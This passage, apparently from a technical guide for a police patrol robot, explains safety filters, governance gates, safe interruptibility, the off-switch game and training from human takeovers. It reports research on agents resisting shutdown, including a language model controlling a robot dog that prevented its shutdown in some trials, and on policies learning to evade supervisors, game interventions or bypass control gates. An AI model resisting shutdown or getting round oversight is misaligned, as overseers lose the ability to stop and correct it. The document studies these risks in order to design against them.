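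The patrol robot's first goal might be to walk the north side of the station until six. If it succeeds, it returns to the station. If a leg motor fails, it sits down and calls for collection. If it can continue only by going more than two metres off the route, it stops and asks the supervisor. Separating the last two endings makes sense because a robot that has reached a legal limit still works and usually needs a different next step from one that has broken down.

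Before launch, software translates the chart into formal logic and checks that the robot can carry out every goal and recognise every constraint. It can then prove that no path through the mission breaks a constraint. But Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that this proof assumes the robot can recognise an imminent breach. If the patrol robot's position estimate is off by three metres, it can follow a proven mission and still walk down the wrong side of the street.

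### Shields and barrier functions

For policies that learn by trial and error, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a checking layer that software constructs from a formal specification. This "shield" can sit in front of the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit behind the learner and replace the chosen action only if it is unsafe. Both arrangements require an abstract model of the surroundings, which is manageable for a water tank, one of the paper's examples, but much harder for a pavement.

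For movement near people, a rule about speed and distance is more practical. Control barrier functions are a standard way to write one, and *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind. The engineer first chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For the patrol robot, this could be

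*h* = distance to the nearest person − 1 metre

The checking layer then requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, which is negative when the robot approaches. The engineer sets the constant α, which determines how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. If the person stands still, the approach speed may not exceed α × (distance − 1 metre). With α = 1 per second, a robot two metres away may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and a robot 1.2 metres away at up to 0.2 metres per second.

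| Distance to a stationary person | Highest approach speed, α = 1 per second | Highest approach speed, α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 1.5 m/s (the robot's normal speed) | no restriction |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | no restriction |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

If a proposal breaks the rule, the layer replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual form, which adapted to the patrol robot is

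minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where *u*ₚ is the velocity that the policy proposed and *u* is the velocity that the robot will carry out. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres a second towards someone two metres away, the motor controller receives 1 metre a second in the same direction. The rule restricts only the part of the velocity that points towards the person, so a robot that is already alongside can walk on at full speed.

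The method guarantees that a robot that starts outside the one-metre line will stay outside it. Even if the robot approaches as fast as the rule allows, *h* shrinks at a rate proportional to its own value, so it never reaches zero. At that fastest approach, a robot that starts 2.5 metres away is 1.55 metres away after one second and 1.07 after three.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can brake as hard as the rule requires. The required braking is greatest when the rule first takes effect, when it equals α times the robot's speed. At 1.5 m/s, α = 1 requires a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², which the robot can just manage on wet paving. α = 2 requires 3 m/s², the robot's limit on dry ground. A larger α lets the robot keep up its speed in a crowd, but it may then be unable to brake hard enough in the rain.

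If someone walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres a second from two metres away, the rule with α = 1 requires the robot to back away at 0.4 metres a second. If a wall is behind the robot, no command satisfies the rule, and Agarwal's software carries out the policy's original proposal and logs it. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, but the patrol robot should stand still, since a person who walks up to a stationary robot is in much less danger than one the robot walks into.

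### When the measured distance is wrong

The calculation uses the distance that the robot measures, and the guarantee fails if that measurement is wrong. Suppose a person is 1.2 metres away but the robot's cameras measure the distance as 2 metres, perhaps because of a reflection in a shop window. The checking layer then allows 1 metre a second instead of 0.2. If the error stays the same, the robot continues until it measures 1 metre, when it is actually 20 centimetres from the person. If the cameras miss the person, the layer has no distance to put into the rule and imposes no limit.

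Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper of a robot arm protected by their AEGIS system cannot hit an obstacle, but this guarantee assumes that the software has picked out the right obstacle and enclosed its whole shape. AEGIS selects only the most critical obstacle, while a busy pavement has dozens. More generally, *ATOM-CBF* (2025) states that a command based on a wrong estimate of the robot's situation can violate the safety rule.

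Experiments show that a mathematical safety guarantee may not hold in practice. Agarwal put barrier functions around the gripper, wrist and forearm of a simulated arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, and moved a hazard through the scene. The share of runs with a collision fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent. On a real arm, it fell from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16. This is a large improvement, but a guarantee that held in practice would have prevented every collision. Agarwal explains that the proof requires a fixed hazard and exact measurements, so he presents the reduction as an empirical result.

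Engineers can add a safety margin if they know how large the measurement error can be. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) builds this margin into the rule and relates the worst-case error to how densely the training data cover a situation. In a simplified version for the patrol robot, if measured distances are never wrong by more than 30 centimetres, the layer would subtract 30 centimetres from each one. At a measured two metres, the robot could then approach at 0.7 metres a second. But the margin does not help when the cameras miss a person, and a force can rarely be sure of the maximum error on a street that the training data don't cover. A second sensor of a different type, such as a laser scanner, would be a better use of money than a more elaborate formula.

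### Qin and colleagues' gate

A barrier function controls how the robot moves, but the checking layer also has to control what the robot may do. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a three-part framework for this. The agent interprets the task and proposes actions, as the patrol robot's task planner does. Each capability package contains one skill and a machine-readable description of it, including its preconditions, required permissions and level of risk. The governance layer determines whether the robot may use the skill at that moment.

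Suppose the patrol robot's planner proposes crossing the street. The governance layer first checks whether "cross street" is a registered skill and whether the robot may use it in its present surroundings. A second check, the policy guard, then compares the details of the request with the current rules and returns one of four results:

- **Allow** passes the request on unchanged, as with a walk to the next waypoint.
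- **Modify** changes it to fit the rules, for example by cutting the speed to 0.75 metres a second in the rain.
- **Deny** stops a request that breaks a rule, such as entering a school yard on the force's list of forbidden places.
- **Escalate** refers the request to a person, which is the right result for crossing the street.

While the robot acts, a component called the execution watcher looks for new violations, such as a person entering the work area. When the watcher detects one, the checking layer can pause the action, stop it or hand control to a human.

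Qin and colleagues tested the framework in simulation, using a robot arm on a mobile base. They ran 1,000 trials for each method, half with an unauthorised action and half with a violation that began during execution, such as excessive force. They also built their own imitations of two published systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check plans only before execution.

| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Runtime violations detected | Unsafe continuation |
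|---|---|---|---|
| No governance layer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Imitations of AutoRT and RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Full framework | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

The imitations intercepted the same number of unauthorised actions as the full framework, so its advantage comes from monitoring the robot during execution. Without this monitoring, the simulated robot carried on after every violation. This supports checking proposals throughout a patrol, not only when an officer approves the route. The test of the approval step was weaker because random draws stood in for the human. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but this does not show whether a real supervisor would approve the right requests.

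The framework also needs adapting for the patrol robot, because a learned policy that outputs continuous movement does not call separate skills. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting speed or position directly there. The patrol robot therefore needs two checks. One sits between the task planner and the policy and handles requests such as crossing the street. The other uses the barrier function and sits between the policy and the motor controller.

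Both checks also need memory. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many violations consist of a sequence of individually harmless steps, such as reading a confidential database and then sending an email. Likewise, a check that evaluated each proposal separately would approve every proposal to stand still in a shop doorway, so the layer has to track how long the robot has stood there to enforce the ten-second limit.

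### Complete coverage and correct decisions

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass the gate, but their proof does not cover whether the gate makes the right decision. The gate blocked 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions and let 3.8 per cent through. In the combined count, it examined all 507 of the simulated agent's unauthorised requests, blocked 490 and approved 17. Qin and colleagues trace these errors to violations that depend on context, such as using a registered skill in surroundings where the robot has no permission to use it. Better rules could catch more of these violations, whereas closing a bypass would mean changing the robot's wiring or software.

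The gate also did not block any legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect false rejections in real use.

The detection rate for violations during execution is even weaker evidence about real robots, because the team set the watcher's sensitivity itself. In each of four simulated environments, the watcher detected a violation with a fixed probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The average is 0.6, so a result near 60 per cent was almost inevitable. When the team raised the sensitivity to 1 everywhere, detection rose to 96.4 per cent and unsafe continuation fell to zero. In practice, higher sensitivity also brings more false alarms, which the published sweep of settings does not count.

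Detection was worst, at 24.8 per cent, for people nearby, who are the most important category for a police robot. The watcher was designed to respond to people in only one of the four environments, the one the team had defined as shared with humans. On a public street, the patrol robot would always have to use that setting.

Repeated checks might seem to solve the problem of missed detections. If a watcher detects a violation with probability *s* each time it looks, the chance that it does so at least once in *k* looks is

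1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

For *s* = 0.6 and three checks, this gives 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. The patrol robot checks ten times a second, so three checks would take less than a third of a second.

But the formula assumes that each miss is independent of the last, and misses on a street often have a lasting cause. If low sun hides a person from the camera, it will probably still hide them a tenth of a second later. Suppose the light makes 20 per cent of people undetectable, and the watcher detects each of the others with probability 0.75 per look. It still detects 60 per cent of people in a single look. In three looks it detects 79 per cent, instead of the 94 per cent the formula gives, and it can't detect more than 80 per cent however many times it looks.

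The simulation contains an extreme case of this. The watcher responded to people nearby only when its sensitivity was above 0.7, so at 0.6 it would miss them however often it looked. This helps explain why total detection was only 46.9 per cent when the team used 0.6 in every environment. For the patrol robot, a laser scanner would help more than extra camera frames would, because low sun affects the scanner less than the camera, though heavy rain can interfere with both.

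### One route to the motors

No request can bypass the gate and reach the motors without approval, because the only route to the motors runs through the admission check and then the policy guard. The admission check stops any request it refuses, and the policy guard stops any request it denies or escalates.

The logic is sound, but it assumes that requests can reach execution only through the gate. Qin and colleagues specify this single route in their design, but the proof does not establish that a given robot is built that way. They also examined 240,000 logged decisions from all their methods and found that under their framework no request had reached execution without passing both checks. This is weak evidence about bypasses in a real robot, since a command that goes round the gate may leave no entry in the gate's log. To find such a command, an auditor would have to compare that log with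 a separate record of what the motors received.

A real robot can easily have several routes for commands to reach its motors. Technicians may use a maintenance port that sends commands straight to the motors, and the maker may supply a handheld controller for demonstrations. If the robot's programs share an internal network, a faulty camera program might be able to send a speed command. The control that lets a vendor disable a misused robot is another possible route.

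In the patrol robot, the motor controller should therefore accept movement commands only if they carry a digital signature from the checking layer, which runs on its own processor. The supervisor's steering commands should also pass through the layer, even if some limits are looser for them. The maintenance port should work only when the robot is out of service. The force can test much of this by switching off the checking layer and trying to move the robot by every other route. If the robot moves, commands can reach the motors without passing through the layer.

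These decisions have to come early because they affect parts that the force can't change by itself. Usually only the maker can change which commands a motor controller accepts. If the policy sets joint angles directly, there is no speed command to check, and the checking software would first have to work out where twelve joint angles will take the robot. An authority that discovers this after delivery can still add a layer that checks the planner's requests, but the policy's commands will reach the motors unchecked.

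### What the layer costs in delay and needless halts

The checks take little time to compute. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, the two checks before execution took less than 0.001 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases. They estimate that passing messages between programs on a real robot would add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per call. Agarwal's barrier calculation took 2.2 milliseconds on a laptop processor, during which the patrol robot walks about three millimetres. That delay is negligible for a policy that makes ten proposals a second, but too long for the motor controller, which corrects the joints every 2 milliseconds, so the checking layer should sit between the policy and the controller.

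Old information is a bigger source of delay. Agarwal's system updates the position of a moving hazard every quarter of a second. In that time a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 35 centimetres, more than a third of the patrol robot's one-metre margin.

A checking layer can raise or lower the robot's task success. Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS raised it by nearly 10 per cent, presumably because a collision often ruins the task. Agarwal found small losses with moving hazards. When the hazard moved back and forth, the arm completed 62.8 per cent of its tasks with the filter and 68.6 per cent without it. A police force would probably accept such a loss in return for fewer collisions, but it should expect some patrols to take longer.

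A robot can also get stuck. If a person stands directly between the patrol robot and its next waypoint and the policy keeps proposing to walk straight ahead, the closest permitted command is to slow down, so the robot stops about a metre away even though it could have gone round. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, along with cases in which a system circles endlessly. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) guides the robot back to its task after it has avoided an obstacle. In simulation, this method led to fewer collisions and more completed tasks than AEGIS. If the patrol robot makes no progress for three seconds, the task planner could propose a new waypoint to one side, within two metres of the route.

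False alarms add up quickly at ten checks a second. If the layer wrongly blocks one proposal in 10,000, this happens about 115 times in a shift with four robots. If each block halts a robot until the supervisor releases it, the supervisor has to release one about every four minutes. A better design cancels only the blocked proposal, which delays the robot by a tenth of a second, and has the robot call the supervisor only if the blocks continue for several seconds.

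The checking layer can also crash. Qin and colleagues' framework then halts all actions, which they note can cause failures when time is critical. Halting is still the right default for the patrol robot on a pavement, but on a crossing it leaves the robot standing in traffic. This is another reason to require the supervisor's approval before the robot steps off the kerb.

The one-metre rule may cause the most halts. On a busy pavement people are often only about a metre apart, so the robot would spend much of its patrol waiting for a gap. The force could reduce the distance to half a metre and limit the robot to 0.5 metres a second whenever anyone is within two metres. At that speed it needs only about four centimetres to brake on dry ground, but a half-metre error in measuring distance would use up the entire margin.

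## Training a robot to accept interruption and correction

The checking layer can stop the patrol robot, but stopping it can't correct habits that the policy learned in training. If the reward counts only completed patrols, every stop lowers the score, so training favours any behaviour that leads to fewer stops. Some of that behaviour is welcome, such as giving pushchairs more room. But the policy may also learn to avoid a street where supervisors often intervene, or to hurry through it before anyone can react.

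*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 points for sorting one indoors. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time the robot needs to go out, outdoor work then brings only 0.5 points on average. The owner chose sensible rewards, but the interruptions changed the task the robot was learning, so it learns to stay indoors.

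Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data doesn't solve this. Orseau and Armstrong warn that doing so can introduce another bias. If supervisors stop the patrol robot mostly in dense crowds, for example, the remaining data will contain few dense crowds, and the policy will learn least about the places where good behavior matters most.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong want a robot that learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. They call a learning method safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, the robot follows a substitute policy such as "stand still".

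Whether this works depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Many learning methods store a number *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward that they expect if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new one. Q-learning uses this update:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the reward the robot has just earned, *s*′ is its new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less, as before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The term "max" selects the action *a*′ with the highest estimate in the new situation, even if the robot then does something else.

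SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, differs in one term. It uses the action *a*′ that the robot really takes next:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Suppose the patrol robot is about to enter a market street, where a supervisor stops it half the time. Entering earns 1 point, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Once the robot is inside, we assume for simplicity that walking on is always worth 10 points and standing still is always worth 4. Q-learning computes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 whether or not the supervisor stops the robot. SARSA also computes 10 when the robot walks on, but 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 when it has to stop, so its estimate settles at around 7.3. If a detour round the market is worth 8 points, the robot enters the market under Q-learning and takes the detour under SARSA.

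Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary SARSA is not. They also offer a small repair to SARSA, in which the update during an interruption uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. In the market street, the repaired version would usually compute 10 even while the robot stands still.

The proof for Q-learning comes with strict conditions:

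- The number of possible situations is finite, and the robot can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed bounds.
- The learning rate shrinks over time, but slowly enough that its sum is infinite while the sum of its squares is finite.
- The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its own policy relies more and more on the action with the highest estimate.
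- The probability that the robot obeys an interruption starts below 1 and rises towards 1.

The last condition is awkward for a police force, but it is there because a robot that has to stop every time it reaches a certain corner never learns what is beyond it. One schedule allowed by the proof sets the probability of obeying to 1 − 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, or nearly 28 hours at ten steps a second, the robot would still ignore about 7 per cent of stops. Another schedule counts visits to each situation and reaches 99 per cent obedience after 10,000 visits to the same one. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that the method works only if this schedule is slow enough, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster one would work. Training of this kind should therefore be done in simulation, where an ignored stop harms nobody.

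The theory is harder to apply to real robots. Many walking robots learn through policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly instead of choosing the action with the highest *Q*. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds for testing learning programs, groups policy gradient with SARSA as not safely interruptible in its standard form, though a simple modification sometimes helps. A street seen through cameras also has no finite list of situations that a robot could visit infinitely often.

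Robots that learn together add a further difficulty. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), interruptions can change the joint policy that a central server learns for several robots. If the four patrol robots shared such a server, stops on one robot's route could change how the other three walk.

A police force can avoid much of this by buying a robot whose policy the maker freezes before delivery. Orseau and Armstrong note that the problem arises mainly when a robot keeps learning while people interrupt it. If the maker has already trained a good policy, a later stop changes what the robot does but not what it has learned. But the maker will probably want to retrain the policy on data from the street, which will include every stop. The policy also needs practice in resuming after a takeover. The maker should therefore simulate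 stops and takeovers during training, using updates that don't penalize the policy for the lost time.

Planned stops need different treatment. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is switched off at two every night, which should prepare for the shutdown rather than learn to ignore it. Similarly, a patrol robot whose shift ends at six should not start crossing a road one second before six.

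Safe interruptibility also assumes that the reward is correct. Supervisors often stop a robot because the reward favours an action the robot shouldn't take. If a supervisor stops the patrol robot as it squeezes through a queue, a learning method that ignores interruptions will leave the robot's estimate of that action's value unchanged, and the robot will squeeze through the next queue too.

### The off-switch game

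*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a stop as information about what people want. In the game, a robot can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human supervisor to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to benefit the supervisor, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to them.

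Suppose the patrol robot proposes crossing the street to get past a queue. It estimates that crossing is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Switching itself off has a value of 0 for the robot. A perfect supervisor would allow every good crossing and stop every bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by deferring because the supervisor can tell good crossings from bad ones and the robot can't.

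Now suppose the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the crossing is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This exceeds 4 only while *e* is below one third.

| Supervisor's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 |
| 25% | 5 | 4 |
| 33.3% | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 4 |

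For an action that brings a gain *g* with probability *p* and a loss *l* otherwise, waiting pays as long as

*e* < (1 − *p*)*l* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*l*)

If the robot's confidence that crossing is good, *p*, rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the highest error rate at which it should still wait falls from 33 to 9.5 per cent. If it is certain, it has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake. The central result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is that the robot's incentive to accept a stop comes from its uncertainty about what people want, combined with evidence that people choose reasonably well. If the robot treated stops as random events, it would gain nothing by allowing them.

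Real supervisors don't err equally often in all cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model one who errs mostly when little is at stake and who allows an action worth *U* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the supervisor wrongly refuses 27 per cent of the good crossings but wrongly allows only 12 per cent of the dangerous ones. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which is still better than acting at once. But the theory doesn't recommend obeying everybody. A driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch.

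Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less able to pick out actions worth proposing. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from, and a patrol robot has a great many.

### Disputes about the game

This calculation depends on the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot with a wrong model of human preferences can become overconfident and obey less than it should. Suppose crossings are dangerous 20 per cent of the time but the patrol robot estimates 1 per cent. It would then wait only for a supervisor who errs less than 2 per cent of the time. It would bypass one who errs 10 per cent of the time, although at the true rate of danger waiting for that supervisor is worth 6.8 points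 and acting at once only 4.

The supervisor may also see less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that this gap gives even a robot built to help the supervisor new incentives to disable its off switch. A robot can always defer to a supervisor who is fully informed and perfectly rational, but a supervisor watching four robots doesn't meet either condition.

Asking also has a downside, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines. In the crossing example, if delay and distraction subtract 2 points for each request, waiting is worth 6 − 12*e*, and the robot does better by waiting only if the supervisor errs less than one time in six.

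*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the supervisor's errors unrealistic and solves the game for arbitrary ones. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of their original game, which consists of a single decision and gives the robot no source of information except the supervisor's response. A robot that could learn what people want in some other way might do best to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

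A more basic objection concerns systems without such uncertainty. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a capable agent with any settled goal has a reason to make human overrides less likely, unless it expects them to correct its mistakes. This applies even if the goal is to keep people well, because people can remain well after losing effective control. Clark also describes a formal argument by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent which learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. The philosopher Gallow, however, holds that such incentives bias an agent's choices but do not guarantee them, and that we should put the chance that an agent with randomly selected desires will choose what promotes its own survival at no more than even. These arguments are theoretical and do not measure how often a trained robot avoids being switched off.

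Experimental evidence is limited. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ambiguous instructions may explain this, since a model told to patrol, but not told that a shutdown takes priority, may treat the patrol as the more important order. Telling the model to allow shutdown made the behaviour less frequent, which fits this explanation, but did not end it in simulation, so ambiguity may not be the only cause.

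*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a lexicographic utility can solve the shutdown problem. Such a utility ranks actions as a dictionary orders words, comparing them on one criterion and using the next only to break ties. If the top criterion is whether the robot allows people to stop it, no number of points for finishing a patrol can make up for preventing a stop. Uncertainty then governs the remaining decisions, such as whether to ask before crossing.

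Such an order is difficult to build into a learned policy, because training can only make the behaviour more likely. In the patrol robot, the checking layer imposes the order from outside the policy. The off-switch game is more useful to the maker as a warning that, if the simulated supervisors in training make too many mistakes, a policy that scores well will have learned to get round them.

### Turning takeovers into training data

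A stop shows only that something was wrong. A takeover, in which the supervisor steers the robot directly, also shows what the robot should have done, so robot makers value takeovers as training data.

Human interruptions and corrections are particularly useful against drift, the build-up of small mistakes in policies that learn from demonstrations. DAgger, a 2011 method, reduces drift by asking an expert for the right action in situations the robot has reached by itself. However, the expert must give these answers without full control of the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this can make the robot less safe and the answers worse, because a person who steers without seeing an immediate response perceives a lag. In their version, the human decides when to take over and then has full control. It outperformed both DAgger and plain imitation on a simulated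 and a real driving task.

Later systems applied the idea to robot arms. Sirius, from 2023, used human help to rescue a robot from failures while it worked and to improve its policy over time. HIL-SERL combined demonstrations and live corrections with reinforcement learning on real robots, which sped up learning substantially. Both summaries come from *ROVE* (2026), in which the robot maker XPENG and three universities apply the same approach to a humanoid with a vision-language-action model.

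*ROVE* describes in detail how to turn a human takeover into data. The humanoid starts a task, such as erasing a whiteboard, under its own policy. When a supervisor sees a failure coming, the software pauses the policy. A separate operator, wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment, copies the robot's posture as closely as possible, then takes control and finishes the task. A filter smooths the handover so that the joints don't jerk. Afterwards, the team cuts out the pause and divides the recording into three parts: the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment to the robot's position, and the recovery.

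The training program then scores the recording. It deducts 1 point for each step and 500 for a failure by the robot. It also deducts 500 points for a takeover, applied at the end of the adjustment period, so that the actions that led to it receive low values. A second network learns to predict the remaining score from any moment in a task. The program uses these predictions to label as "good" the 30 per cent of action sequences that most improve the predicted score. It trains the policy on all the sequences with their labels, and when the robot is in use, the software steers the policy towards "good" sequences.

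Over three rounds of takeovers and retraining, the humanoid's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing the whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread into a toaster. These are large gains, but the tests were small. The 80 per cent figure comes from 16 successes in 20 trials, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 per cent.

Copying supervisors directly can make a robot perform worse. In the same experiments, the team also trained the humanoid with HG-DAgger, which treats everything the person does during a takeover as correct. The resulting policy often hesitated and did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone. Even skilled operators fumble briefly when they take over a body with 50 controlled dimensions, and the policy had learned the fumbling too. A patrol robot with a joystick is much easier to steer, but a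 supervisor who has just switched from another robot's screen will also need a second or two to get oriented.

Other recent projects try to learn more from each correction. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses a vision-language model to suggest why the person took over, so that the robot can apply the lesson to other objects and scenes. With only five to eight corrections per task, its robots achieved 61 per cent task progress in the real world, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. *BEE* (2026) estimates how consistently people correct each part of a movement and makes the policy follow only the consistent parts closely. If supervisors always steer the patrol robot to the left of a doorway but at different speeds, the policy keeps closely to the direction but not to the speed. On three real tasks and one simulated one, *BEE* averaged 91.2 per cent success, against 57.5 and 42.1 per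 cent for two other methods. *PACER* (2026), in its survey of the field, describes a further approach that turns each takeover into a pair of actions, one preferred and one rejected.

All these robots were handling objects. *ROVE* lists walking while working, and the safety of interventions during it, as future problems. So a police force has good reason to believe takeovers can improve a robot's policy, but little evidence of how much they would improve its conduct on a crowded pavement.

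### Late and selective takeovers

A supervisor who takes over just before a collision teaches the robot how to escape one, but not how to avoid getting into that position, because the robot's mistake came several seconds earlier. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested how much this matters in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They trained a simulated humanoid on three equal-sized sets of corrections that differed in how late a simulated expert stepped in. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. The measure of runs that ended early was about three times as high with long delays as with short ones.

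Human experts supervising simulated cars in the same study were also late, sometimes because they didn't react in time and sometimes because they waited to see if the car would recover by itself. *MILE* (2025), which models when people intervene, also notes that they may wait for a recoverable failure before taking control. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as a policy improves, because people come to trust it. Longer delays may make the corrections worse.

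One way to handle late interventions is to have the expert rate how late each one was, on a four-point scale from a minor slip to a crash that was already unavoidable. The training program uses these ratings to work out which earlier actions were probably to blame. On a simulated motorway, 34 per cent of runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85 per cent under HG-DAgger, though the cars drove slightly slower. When the program used a preset guess instead of the expert's rating, the figure rose to 58 per cent. At a simulated junction the improvement was much smaller, from 45 to 40 per cent. The method also took considerable effort, as the experts intervened more than 2,200 times, but a patrol supervisor could give such a rating with one tap after each takeover.

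The moment of takeover is thus a poor dividing line between bad behaviour and good, because the mistake usually starts before it and the useful correction starts after it. *ROVE* reports that success at erasing the whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 per cent when the program applied the penalty at the start of the takeover instead of after the adjustment, with otherwise identical settings. The patrol robot makes 20 proposals during a two-second delay, so the maker needs the records from before the takeover as well as the supervisor's steering.

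Supervisors also take over only when they notice a problem, so a robot that blocks a doorway while its supervisor is watching another screen gets no correction. If the training program treats every uncorrected step as approved, the robot will learn that blocking doorways is acceptable. Uneven supervision can also bias the policy. If supervisors watch the robot more closely in the shopping district than on a housing estate, they will correct its behavior toward shoppers more often than its behavior toward residents, and it may continue to treat residents worse.

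### Limits imposed during training

Engineers can also build limits into the training process itself. Instead of fixing the penalty for touching a person at 50 points, they fix how often it may happen and let the training program find the penalty:

maximise the expected reward, subject to: expected contacts per patrol ≤ *d*

A common method starts with some penalty λ for each contact and raises it while contacts exceed *d*. When the patrol robot meets the queue across the pavement, going round loses it 12 points, and squeezing through carries a one-in-ten chance of contact, so squeezing through scores higher while λ is below 120. If this produces too many contacts, the program raises λ above 120, and the policy learns to go round. The engineers don't have to guess the right penalty, and the force can take *d* straight from its specification.

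But a limit on the average contact rate can still allow frequent contact in one district. Suppose *d* is one contact per 1,000 patrols, and the robot patrols ten districts equally often. A policy that touches no one in nine districts but touches someone once in every 100 patrols in the tenth meets the limit exactly. If simulated pedestrians step aside more readily than real ones, the policy can also satisfy the limit in training and exceed it as soon as it enters service. And because the program raises the penalty only after contacts have occurred, it may break the limit many times during training, which is another reason to train in simulation.

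A policy can also stay within every limit without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this with a simulated lunar lander. An emergency stop ended the flight whenever the craft came down too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it triggered no stops but never landed.

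Pronovost and colleagues explain this by treating stops as a constraint that rules out some policies. If a supervisor stopped the robot at every departure from ideal behaviour, only the ideal policy would remain. A supervisor who intervenes only in emergencies leaves a huge range of policies, many of them useless. For example, the patrol robot could avoid nearly all stops by standing in a quiet corner until six.

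The team's solution is to start from a policy that already contains some knowledge of the task. During retraining, the program subtracts a point for each stop and a further amount for departing from the earlier policy. The lander then learned to land, and the method also worked when the simulated stops came late. It helps only if the earlier policy contains useful knowledge. When the team started from one that had learned only from stops and succeeded about half the time, retraining brought no meaningful improvement. All the supervisors in these tests were simulated.

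When a maker claims that its robot needs fewer interventions after retraining, the number of stops may have fallen because the robot now gives people more room, or because it has learned to avoid busy streets. To tell which, the force needs to compare how far the robot walked in each street before and after retraining, and check whether stops per metre fell in the busy ones.

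## Stopping, taking over and giving orders

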